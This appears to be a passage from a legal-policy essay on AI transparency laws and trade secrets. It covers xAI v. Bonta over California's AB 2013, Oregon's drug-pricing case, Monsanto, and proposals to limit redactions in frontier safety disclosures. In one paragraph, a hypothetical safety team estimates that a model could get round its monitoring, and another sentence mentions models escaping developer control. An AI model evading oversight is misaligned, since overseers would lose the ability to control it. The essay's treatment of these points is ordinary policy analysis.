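xAI came closest on speech. A law that compels speech may have to pass "strict scrutiny", which means that the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between products, and applied a milder test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim eventually, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood.

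xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's defence there is that it asks only for general descriptions, that these help people compare AI systems and trace their biases, and that xAI still hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state as claiming "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. The case page, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), summarises its argument that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products deserve relaxed review.

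*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, because the law's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries.

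Even a clear win for California would settle little about safety documents. OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 names only broad groups of sources, such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data. A court could easily decide that requiring such a summary takes no one's property, and still object to a law that made OpenAI publish the details of an unreleased model's training.

### Whether exemptions create the expectation

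The frontier safety laws avoid xAI's objection by letting developers redact their trade secrets. Hattingh thinks that if a company's claim depends on what it could reasonably expect, exempting every trade secret without qualification teaches companies to expect secrecy, even for information about catastrophic risks. A later, stricter legislature might then have to pay companies for information that the original law could have made disclosable from the start.

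An Oregon case about drug prices gives this argument some support. Oregon required drug companies to report cost and pricing information, and the state could publish even trade secrets if the public interest required it. The trade association PhRMA challenged this power before Oregon had used it to publish any secret, according to Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law. A trial court ruled that it was a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed that the takings claim failed. He reasoned that companies in Oregon could not reasonably expect absolute protection because the state's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

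That was one judge's reasoning, though. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* explains that PhRMA lost mainly because it challenged the power to publish as a whole, so it had to show that every possible publication would be a taking. A company whose secret Oregon had published might do better. In February 2026, PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court to review the case.

Hattingh proposes two amendments to AI transparency laws. The first would stop developers from redacting a trade secret if disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact information for other reasons, such as national security, and the law could fully exempt some information, including model weights.

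The second amendment is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions, with its reasons.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The public gets the revised document.

A legislature could make the review optional or compulsory, or give it to an independent body. Hattingh considers the first of the two amendments more important because it would shape expectations even if nobody contested a redaction. The second seems easier to defend in court because an official can read a redacted passage in confidence without destroying the trade secret. EPA's reviews also suggest that weak claims are common.

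The public-interest limit would sometimes force a company to give up a real secret. One example is Hattingh's safety test, which rivals could copy once they knew its premise. If the public couldn't judge the developer's claims about risk without knowing the premise, the developer would have to publish it and lose its advantage. If the developer had invented the test while the law still exempted all trade secrets, it might have a good claim for compensation.

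The danger Hattingh describes is real but probably limited in time. Congress promised secrecy in 1972 but withdrew the promise in 1978, and EPA could publish data submitted after that. By the same reasoning, a state that tightened its rules in 2030 would mainly risk having to pay for secrets from before 2030, many of which would be out of date. A training method that a developer had kept improving for years would be a harder case.

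### Advice to legislators

Musser expects AI companies to bring more of these cases. US copyright law requires a human author, which a model's weights lack, and patent law excludes abstract ideas such as the description of a new algorithm. Trade secrecy is therefore often a developer's only legal protection. Musser gives regulators four pieces of advice.

Regulators don't always need transparency to address a harm. A state worried about discrimination could set a numerical limit on how differently a model may treat two groups, and enforce it without publishing the training data. This is sensible where regulators know what to measure, but nobody has agreed on a comparable number for the chance that a model escapes its developer's control.

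In light of *Monsanto*, a law that requires developers to submit information to get a licence should not promise to keep that information secret forever. Some scholars believe that any takings claim fails without such a promise. Others reply that the government can't make a company give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence.

A law that forces publication could give companies a way to claim compensation, which Musser thinks may matter most. The pesticide law sent disputes about payment to arbitration first, and a court is less likely to strike down a whole statute if companies can bring such claims. But the state would then have to pay the successful ones, and an arbitrator would struggle to value a method that might be worth billions this year and nothing in two years.

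A government that forces companies to publish trade secrets should be ready to defend that decision in court. Governments sometimes don't have to pay for property they take in an emergency, and states have more freedom when they protect public health. Musser suggests that safety-testing disclosures might qualify, but does not predict that courts would agree.

Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, take a different approach from Hattingh. They reject proposals to exempt areas of significant public interest from trade secret protection because they expect such exemptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They would instead secure the public's right to know through third-party participation and "public-interest stewardship". For example, a university group or a consumer organisation might read a developer's test records in confidence and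 answer questions from the public.

Unlike a fixed exception, such a group could respond to worries that a legislature had not foreseen, and it would keep the secret intact. But members of the public would have to trust the group's answers, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment have to trust METR. Hattingh's limit, where it applies, at least lets everyone see the evidence.

### What weak protection could cost

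The case against all these proposals starts with the familiar argument that secrecy lets companies recover what they spend on research. xAI has spent money finding data that its competitors lack, which would make little sense if it had to publish a list of that data. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) likewise complains that Oregon can destroy a trade secret's value whenever it decides that publication is in the public interest. A company deciding whether to spend $100 million on research can't easily predict whether an official will favor publication five years later.

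Monsanto's behaviour is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. The Supreme Court noted that the company had continued to expand its research and submit data after the 1978 law made much of the data open to the public. But the law also stopped rivals from using data on new ingredients for ten years and required them to offer payment for some years after that. Because Monsanto had this protection from free riders, its continued investment is weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to publish everything and received nothing in return.

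Forced publication may also lead engineers to write risk assessments more cautiously, because they expect outsiders to read them. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can get round its monitoring. In a private memo, the team would give the figure and explain its doubts. If the memo might end up on the company's website, a lawyer could ask the team to write that "some uncertainty remains", or to discuss the matter by phone. The public would then get a document without the estimate, and so would the company's own managers.

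This could still happen under Hattingh's public-interest limit, since developers would still choose what to put in a safety framework. A law can reduce the problem by listing the records that a developer must create, as the process-safety rule does, but it can't easily make people write frankly. Confidential disclosure causes some of the same caution, because a regulator can fine a company for what it reads, but it is less threatening than disclosure to every rival, journalist and plaintiff's lawyer.

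### Whether a confidential rule would do better

A law modelled on paragraph (p) would leave a developer's secrets intact, so it should face fewer takings objections than one that requires publication. Most of what the courts have written supports this.

Under Monsanto, an owner keeps its right in a trade secret if it tells only people bound to secrecy, so a per se claim against a rule requiring confidential disclosure would be very weak. The three-factor test also looks favourable to such a rule, because the developer loses little value and already shares secrets with staff and contractors in confidence. xAI itself complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. Hattingh accepts, in xAI's favour, that disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of the public interest.

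Free speech objections may also be weaker when a company reports to the government. Bernal distinguished laws that require this from those that make a company address the public directly, and the Ninth Circuit applied the milder test to Oregon's reporting rules. But reporting to officials doesn't always avoid strict scrutiny. xAI cites an earlier decision in which the same court applied it to content moderation reports that California required from social media companies.

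A developer could still argue that forced access is a taking. xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms. A law that made a developer admit evaluators to its offices would also give outsiders a right to enter. The Court also said that government health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. That should protect visits by officials, but private evaluators are a harder case. Paragraph (p) largely avoids this problem because employers choose their own analysts and auditors, and Illinois lets developers choose their auditors too.

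Monsanto also limits what officials may do with a secret after reading it. The Court treated EPA's use of one company's data to evaluate a rival's application as a possible taking, even if EPA never published the data. An AI developer could make a similar complaint if a regulator learned of its cheap safety test in confidence and then told its competitors to adopt the test. Regulators would want to share good safety methods this way, so a law might need to let them do so and provide for paying the developer.

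Leaks are the most obvious practical risk. If an official emails an unredacted report to the wrong person, the secret is lost just as if the state had published it. A court might treat the leak as an accident rather than a taking, and the developer might then recover nothing.

Freedom-of-information requests are a slower risk, because a later legislature can repeal the exemptions that now cover much of what developers file. Companies that gave data to the government before 1972 found out that the government could publish the data years later without paying them. Drug companies likewise sent their reports to an Oregon state agency, which could then decide to publish them.

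A developer's lawyers would therefore want an explicit promise of secrecy before handing anything over, but Musser advises states not to make an open-ended one. A law could instead promise lasting confidentiality for weights and training methods, and make clear from the start that the state may publish incident facts, test results and an evaluator's conclusions. Developers would then know, before they created information, whether they could expect to keep it secret.
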